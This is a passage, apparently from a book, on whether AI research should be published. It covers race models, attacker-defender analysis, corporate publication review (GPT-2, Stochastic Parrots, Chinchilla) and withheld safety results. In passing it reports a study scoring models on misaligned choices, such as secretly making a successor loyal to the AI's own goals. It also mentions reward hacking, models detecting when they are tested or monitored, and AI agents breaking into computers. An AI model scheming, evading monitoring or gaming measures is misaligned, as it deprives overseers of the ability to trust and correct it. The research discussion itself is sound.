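When e = 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 has a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If it is ahead by only 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. In the second case, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would need a safety level below 0.05, and its expected payoff would also be below 0.05, so it does not try.

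If publishing source code narrowed the gap from 0.6 to 0.2, it would triple the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to reduce enmity. If the same publication also lowered enmity from 0.8 to 0.25, safety would rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent. In this example the gap shrinks to a third of its former size, so sharing reduces the risk only if enmity falls to less than a third of its former level.

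Nobody can measure a company's capability or enmity on these scales, so only the direction of the results is useful. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger. So far, AI companies have released competing systems every few months, and none has won permanently. A company that expects another chance soon may be less tempted to take risks than the formula implies.

### What rivals know about each other

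The result above assumes that each team knows its own capability and the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know neither. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting.

With two teams and no information, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), again capped at 1. With private information, a team of capability c chooses s = c/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk.

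The table gives the chance of disaster, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 73% |

In every column, the teams are safest when they lack information. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. The middle column also supports Bostrom's worry that openness brings more competitors to the front, because the danger is much greater with five teams than with two.

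The order of the other two cases, private and public information, varies. With private information, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, two strong teams will take large risks if they happen to be close in strength, which makes public information more dangerous in the first column. Public information is safer in the last column, where enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more than skill.

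In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies can no longer be totally ignorant of one another's progress, because they now announce benchmark scores with every new model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the model more realistic by adding luck, so that the better team usually wins but not always. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly performance determines who wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time, while at 60 it almost always wins. They find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information stops being safer at a decisiveness of about 6. When decisiveness is low, a team has less to gain by cutting corners against a close rival, and one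 that sees it is far behind may stop competing.

Their historical examples are mixed. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. But Sputnik was real, and its public launch made the Americans speed up a programme they had been content to run slowly. So neither the mathematics nor the history gives companies a general reason to hide what their models can do.

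### Why safety methods are different

In the race model, the dangerous information is about how capable each team is, whereas a paper on a safety method describes a way to be safe with fewer resources.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of precaution reduces a team's progress by one unit. If it instead reduces progress by k units, each team's score is c − ks, and the same three steps give s = Δ/(ke), still capped at 1. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety was 0.25. If somebody publishes a method that halves k for both teams, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 50 per cent, with the gap and enmity unchanged. The model therefore provides an argument for sharing safety methods, which Bostrom also supports.

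His condition is that the openness should not spill over too much into other areas, but this can be hard to ensure. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human preferences, and it also made chatbots far more useful, which gave companies a better product to compete with.

Companies might also respond to a safety method by taking more risk elsewhere. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance. It then raises the possibility that systems might not become safer, because companies might feel confident enough to release much more powerful ones, including some that the method does not work on. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without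 some thought about how to deploy and govern it. This is a good reason to do more than publish, but it does little to justify keeping a safety method secret.

A leading country could also bargain with its discoveries, but only if it had not already published them. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. For knowledge that is valuable but unrelated to safety, selective sharing may sometimes achieve more than open publication.

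### Attackers and defenders

Race models leave out people who want to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a given piece of research would help these people more than those trying to stop them. They wrote soon after OpenAI's decision to withhold its GPT-2 model had divided the field, and found that both sides of the dispute were borrowing their arguments from computer security.

How much a paper helps attackers depends mostly on whether they would otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or hear it from each other, and whether they could use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and years of practice. Even a paper on defence can help attackers, since a description of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

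Publication makes the most difference to people of moderate ability, who can apply an idea but could not have come up with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts depending on what researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that were already close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker programmers, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

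Researchers often say that if they do not publish, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to leave this out of the decision and consider which choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse to publish, and nobody would hold anything back.

Defenders also have to be able to understand and use the research, and publication adds little if they already had it. Somebody has to work on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and people have to adopt it without too much difficulty or expense.

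Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so secrecy protects less. Security researchers therefore normally warn the software's maker and then publish.

Locks are a contrasting case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method, but publishing was normal in computer security, where he had his background.

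Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals telephoned a company and used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive, relying on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Programmers cannot patch this habit, and few people would want to give it up.

Detectors are a partial answer at best. Researchers built Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for its output. The articles that got past the detector were harder to catch, unless the researchers trained it on many of them. A detector for fake voices would have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Moreover, some of the main defenders are large technology companies, whose many AI researchers could have discovered the same things without a publication.

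Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Many AI papers could still be harmless or helpful. Most of their examples also involve AI that imitates people. When AI agents break into computers, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, some of the weaknesses they use are ordinary software flaws. The old argument for disclosure applies to those flaws, but not necessarily to the agents' weights.

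### A worked decision

Suppose a university team has built a program that can copy anyone's voice from ten seconds of speech.

A thousand criminal gangs might use the program. Fifty would develop something similar on their own within the year. Another 150 could build it from a paper, and 600 more could run it if they had the code and weights. The remaining 200 could not use it at all. Each gang with the program steals £100,000 a year. Banks can reduce the losses by ringing customers back, and they do this more widely if the problem is public. They can also train a detector if they have the program.

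| What the team does | Gangs with the program | Losses without new defences | Reduction by defences | Final losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 50 | £5 million | None | £5 million |
| Warns the banks privately | 50 | £5 million | 20% | £4 million |
| Publishes a paper | 200 | £20 million | 30% | £14 million |
| Publishes the paper, code and weights | 800 | £80 million | 50% | £40 million |

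The private warning works best. Full release gives the banks their best defence, but it is by far the worst choice because it also equips 750 gangs that would otherwise have had nothing.

Full release would be better if the gangs were more capable. If 600 of them would have built the program anyway, losses would be £48 million with a private warning and £40 million with full release. The losses are equal at 500 gangs. The team should therefore put much of its effort into finding out what criminals can already do, although it will probably have to guess.

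A better defence would also change the answer. If the discovery were a software flaw, with a patch that stopped 90 per cent of the losses, full disclosure would cost £8 million. If 300 gangs would have found the flaw anyway, telling no one would cost £30 million.

The table covers only security, so it leaves out people who have lost their voices to illness and could use the program to speak again. Shevlane and Dafoe say such benefits may outweigh a security loss. They also advise researchers to judge the whole line of work a paper belongs to, because a program that needs ten seconds of clean speech this year may need only two seconds of a bad recording next year.

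### Warnings as training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will learn that this is how an AI behaves, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment. If it is a serious problem, publishing a warning could help cause the danger it describes.

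In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. The basic version learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which cut the main training data by about 9 per cent. The other two kept the ordinary text and added documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One version's added documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described systems that behaved well in similar situations.

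Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a scenario and gives two possible actions. In one, a model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any further training.

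| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but good examples improved them much more than bad examples worsened them, and the bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the 51 per cent rate of misaligned choices looks more like guessing than a consistent tendency towards bad behaviour.

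Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training to hold conversations and prefer better answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. The version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. The improvement did not hold for every arrangement, and some models that received the bad examples only late in training remained worse afterwards.

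The experiment has several limits, most of which Tice and colleagues point out. The models chose between two written actions, which is much simpler than working for hours as an agent. They were far behind the best models available, and their further training left out methods that the leading companies now use. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers could not repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. They also removed fiction, news and research together, so the results do not show how much of the effect, if any, came from safety papers.

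This is a weak argument against publishing warnings. Companies choose their own training text, so they can add examples of AI behaving well without asking anyone to stop writing about AI behaving badly. In the experiment, adding these examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they also contained the warning. Tice and colleagues released their models and data, including the documents about badly behaved AI.

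They make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it is being monitored. A company can exclude such papers from its training data while people continue to read them online, but a model that can search the web may still find them.

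## How companies decide what to publish

A safety researcher who has found a better way to monitor a model's reasoning may worry that a future model will read her paper. If she works for a company, she also needs its permission to publish. University researchers can normally submit a paper once they think it is ready, but a company can review its employees' work first and then delay it, cut parts of it or refuse to let it be published.

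### From experiment to paper

Companies seldom publish their rules for deciding what research to release, and practice varies. Suppose a company's researchers find that its newest chatbot flatters lonely users twice as often as the previous one did. Reviewers would have to decide whether to publish all of the draft, which includes the test questions, figures from real conversations and a description of the training change that the researchers blame.

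A manager and a few colleagues will probably check the draft for mistakes first. Lawyers may check it for private data and ideas worth patenting, and a security team for anything that could help an attacker. The press office may also want to see it because journalists will read it. Any of these reviewers could delay the paper.

| Objection | What worries the reviewer | What the authors could do |
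|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Somebody could copy the training change to exploit lonely people | Leave out the recipe |
| Trade secrets | Rivals would learn how the company trains its models | Describe the change in general terms |
| Contaminated tests | Later models could learn the questions from the internet and pass without being any better | Keep some of the questions private |
| Lack of time | The company needs the authors for its next model | Publish a short note with the main figures |
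| Reputation | The finding will bring bad headlines, and perhaps lawsuits | Very little |

Authors can usually meet these objections without removing a finding, such as that the chatbot flatters lonely people. Editing will not help if the reviewer objects to the finding itself. A reviewer who fears bad press can also claim that the paper reveals trade secrets, which sounds like a more acceptable reason. A paper can also go unpublished without anyone rejecting it, because its authors have moved on to other work and never finish the draft.

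Outsiders see almost none of this process. A published paper does not normally list what reviewers removed, and an abandoned one leaves no public record. Outside evaluators can at least disclose that a company redacted their report. Four decisions are better known than most because OpenAI announced one in advance, an author protested about another, Hassabis mentioned a third in an interview, and DeepMind staff told a newspaper about the fourth. These four may not be typical, since most decisions get no such publicity.

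### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. OpenAI released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It also published a paper on the research, so the idea was public even though the larger models' weights were not.

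What followed was a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and looks for harm in between.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template contract for sharing models |
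| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, say OpenAI delayed release so that it could study each model before releasing a larger one and so that other people could prepare for more machine-written text. The company's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and fraudulent emails, mostly from people who did not understand the technology well, but no sign that anyone had written code to do this.

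OpenAI also gave four university partners early access to the larger models, under a non-commercial contract or through a secure interface. Negotiating the terms took a lot of work.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. They gave it the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. In one group, 72 per cent of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study with a script choosing the samples. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

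To study how extremists might use GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. The Grover detector missed most of this text but rarely flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, there was reason to suspect that a machine wrote some of them.

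The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether people could still detect GPT-2's text after further training of the model. The November report has appendices on the Cornell and Middlebury work but none on the Oregon and Texas projects, so OpenAI released the full model before it had published much from half of its partners.

OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. If machine-written posts were rare, most of the posts it flagged could still be human-written. Suppose that one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per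 cent accurate.

It is hard to say how much these findings influenced the release. OpenAI had warned that a partner's results could change its plans. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the Cornell credibility scores as a reason to go ahead. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one before that. The last increase was small, but that is a weak argument for release, because a company could use it to justify any number of small steps. None of the published documents specified in advance what score, or how much misuse, would have stopped the release.

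Other developers were also catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, while Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his after talking to other researchers. By November some organisations had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule so that the field would have an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues admit that before the announcement OpenAI had not known whether other labs would soon publish something similar.

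The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers in universities had reacted mostly with hostility. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The lack of visible misuse nine months later fits both their view and the view that the delay worked. Solaiman and colleagues also concede that a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have used GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing.

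Staged release has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the material held back for later stages doesn't leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Second, the developer chooses who gets early access, so testers may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice.

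### "Stochastic Parrots"

The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" was about a paper that had no code or model weights to withhold. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research team on AI ethics, wrote it in 2020 with colleagues at Google and with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. They argued that large language models string words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They also warned that training on huge amounts of web text uses a lot of energy and teaches models the prejudices in that text. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

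That November, Google's managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google asked for two weeks. He also complained that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are fair criticisms of a draft, but authors can add missing references, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper. Some Google researchers said publicly that when they had submitted papers for internal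 review, reviewers had checked only for sensitive information, not the quality of the literature review.

Google may have honestly objected to the paper's quality and still held it to a stricter standard than usual because the subject was awkward. Reuters reported later that month that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers working on a different paper to strike a positive tone.

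The paper came out in March 2021. Gebru was by then free to sign it, and Mitchell appeared under a thinly disguised name. Google had dismissed Mitchell in February, saying that she had broken its rules on confidential files. Several other Google authors had taken their names off. Bender and McMillan-Major worked at a university, not Google, so the company could not have stopped them from publishing. No internal appeal could have given the paper that protection. The dispute also brought it far more readers than papers on the ethics of language models normally get.

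### Chinchilla

DeepMind faced a different problem in early 2022, when its researchers found that much of the industry was training models inefficiently. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Developers had been using most of any extra computing to add parameters. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out at about 5 × 10²³ operations. The company's new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and was cheaper to run because it was smaller.

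The lesson was that developers should increase the number of parameters and the amount of training data together. A lesson this short cannot be released in stages, the way a company can release four sizes of a model one at a time. Any competitor with enough chips and text could apply it immediately.

According to TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing a finding would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms might use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the board, which has members from all parts of the company. If the members disagree, DeepMind's executives decide. Hassabis, the CEO, told TIME that one reason for publishing was that "we weren't the only people to know".

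This is the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside. It is stronger if the others really were about to publish, but Hassabis did not name them or give the board's other reasons. Outsiders learned of the discussion only from an interview the following January. The board deserves some credit for considering the danger. DeepMind also published the method without the model's weights, which limited what people without large computers could do with it.

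In the same interview, Hassabis complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the industry's research and contribute nothing. He suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly.

### Google DeepMind's review in 2025

Two years later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying they could not imagine the company putting out "the transformer papers"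 today. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots.

An embargo on strategic papers mostly protects commercial secrets, and rivals' engineers lose the most from it. Withholding evidence of models' weaknesses matters more for safety. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. People who used either company's products might have wanted to know. DeepMind could reasonably fear that an attack on a competitor's model would look like marketing, but it could have passed the results to independent researchers to check.

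All of this evidence is anecdotal. The scientists were anonymous, some had left the company, and they did not say how many papers DeepMind had stopped or how many of those were about safety. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, though it gave the affected developers time to fix them. Several people made specific claims about the embargo and the extra approvals. The claims about unflattering results are harder to judge, because an author whose paper fails review may blame politics when the paper was weak.

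Companies can also be late in publishing safety reports on their models. In August 2025 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They asked the company to publish such reports on a fixed timetable, to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to name the outside bodies that had tested it. The definition of deployment matters because a company that calls a public release an experiment can argue that its report is not yet due. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a "frontier model" because some of its other systems did better on many tests.

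### Counting what companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "fairness", then had a language model check the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

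By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety or reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers, about one in six compared with one in eight of the universities'. Most of the companies' safety work was about testing and aligning models, usually before release, while the universities did more on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for topics that matter once people are using a system. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from their counts.

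| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
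| Audits, model cards and standards | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A system is reward hacking when it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect these subjects, which make up 4 per cent of company papers. The share at universities is only 6 per cent, though, and the rates vary a good deal by subject. Relative to their output, companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation but twice as much on hallucinations, which annoy paying customers. The two groups published on flattery and persuasion at the same very low rate, so neither was producing much research that would have covered the harm to lonely users of a flattering chatbot.

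The numbers are small, and the method misses papers that use other words. The method also counts each safety paper under only one heading, so some work on flattery ended up under alignment. The sample leaves out papers that appeared only on Meta's website. More importantly, a count of published papers cannot distinguish research a company never did from research it did but did not publish. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure, suspect commercial motives, but the table would look the same if the companies had hired few people who study medicine.

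The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This decline came before the Financial Times report. Strauss and colleagues suggest that competition and DeepMind's new responsibility for the Gemini chatbot both contributed. Publications also fell at Microsoft and at three of the six universities, and corporate secrecy is unlikely to explain the decline at the universities.

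The companies' papers had received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. If a company filters its results, it therefore affects work that other researchers rely on heavily.

Another measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing used and the effects on users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies between the two editions, so the fall only partly reflects a change in behaviour. A high score also does not prove that a company publishes its bad news, because a company can answer many of the questions without revealing a damaging experiment.

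Direct evidence about unpublished safety work is scarce, since companies keep no public register of the studies they start. In one 2026 case, METR read both the public and the private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is one report from one company, but it is stronger evidence than the anecdotes because METR made the claim under its own name and had read both versions.

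### How withheld results mislead readers

A company can mislead its readers without publishing anything false. Suppose 1,000 studies each examine a different possible risk, and half of the risks are real. Each study detects a real risk 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the risk is not real. The company publishes every reassuring result but withholds half of the alarming ones.

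| Result | Risk is real | Risk is not real | Studies run | Studies published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 400 | 50 | 450 | 225 |
| Reassuring | 100 | 450 | 550 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 775 |

Alarming results make up 45 per cent of the studies but only 29 per cent of the published papers (225 of 775). A reader who knew how reliable the studies were, but not that some results had been withheld, would estimate from the published papers that about 27 per cent of the risks were real, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Withholding results does not make the published papers less accurate, so her only mistake is treating them as a fair sample of all the studies.

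Now suppose she learns that the company ran a particular study and never published it. In this example the company withholds only alarming results, so the study must be one of the 450 that produced them. Of those, 400 concerned real risks, so the probability that this risk is real is 400/450, or about 0.89. It would be the same if the company had published the result.

She can draw that conclusion only if she knows the study took place. If the company had studied just half of the risks, and she did not know which, the absence of a paper would raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.57, because most of the risks without a paper would be ones nobody had studied. Medicine has dealt with this by having researchers register clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when the results fail to appear. AI companies could do the same for safety studies, and could describe a sensitive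 one in a single line.

Ordinary delays weaken the inference from a missing study to a real risk, too. If a fifth of the reassuring studies also went unpublished because the researchers were too busy, the company would hold back 225 alarming results and 110 reassuring ones. Given a missing study, the probability of a real risk would then be about 0.66. If busy researchers and nervous reviewers together stopped alarming and reassuring results equally often, a missing study would not be evidence either way. It would therefore be unfair to treat every unpublished study as a cover-up. A company could show that it wasn't hiding risks by publishing its reasons for dropping studies, or just the number of alarming and reassuring results it dropped.

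These percentages are invented, and no one outside the companies knows the real ones. But whatever the exact percentages, if a company withholds alarming results more often than reassuring ones, its published work makes the world look safer than its own staff know it to be.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Companies sometimes publish information they would normally keep secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on how well the company's models had learned during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but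 he decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text the model has never seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the text, OpenAI used code from its own internal software. A lower score is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻ᴸ.

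| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The score improvements look small compared with the abilities that came with them. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will happen at a score of 0.70. He expects more capable models will more often detect when someone is testing them. He also thinks AI systems could make a burst of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up.

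He proposes that companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He has not proposed a number for the limit.

A speed limit based only on perplexity would miss a major source of progress. Teaching models to reason at length before answering made them much more capable but does not lower their perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so such a limit would have registered almost none of the progress between them. Pachocki lists this problem himself, which is presumably why he wants other measurements as well.

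Some text is impossible to predict, so the score also has a floor, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 would then remove about a fifth of the error that a better model could avoid, while the later, smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. A company could therefore appear to be slowing down when it was not.

Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and hoped that other companies would follow. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might result from how the company took its measurements. Outsiders cannot check this because the test uses private code.

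Anthropic had made a different choice two weeks earlier. METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

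The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A perplexity score shows how good a model is without explaining how the company made it, whereas an account of what is speeding up research might help a rival achieve the same speedup. Anthropic could therefore publish its scores and keep the explanation private. Zvi calls on it to do so, but allows that securities law may make this difficult until mid-December because the company has only just sold shares to the public. It is also unclear why OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of its acceleration in 2026 to automation when METR's estimate for Anthropic is so high. The companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things.

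Microsoft followed OpenAI and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Readers can compare this directly with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft had permission to use the same test code and splits text into tokens in the same way. Other companies, which have neither advantage, would need a common test set and a measure that does not depend on how each company splits text, such as error per byte. Someone would also have to keep the test set secret from all of them, since a company that trained on it could inflate its score.

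## Debate and prediction before systems are powerful

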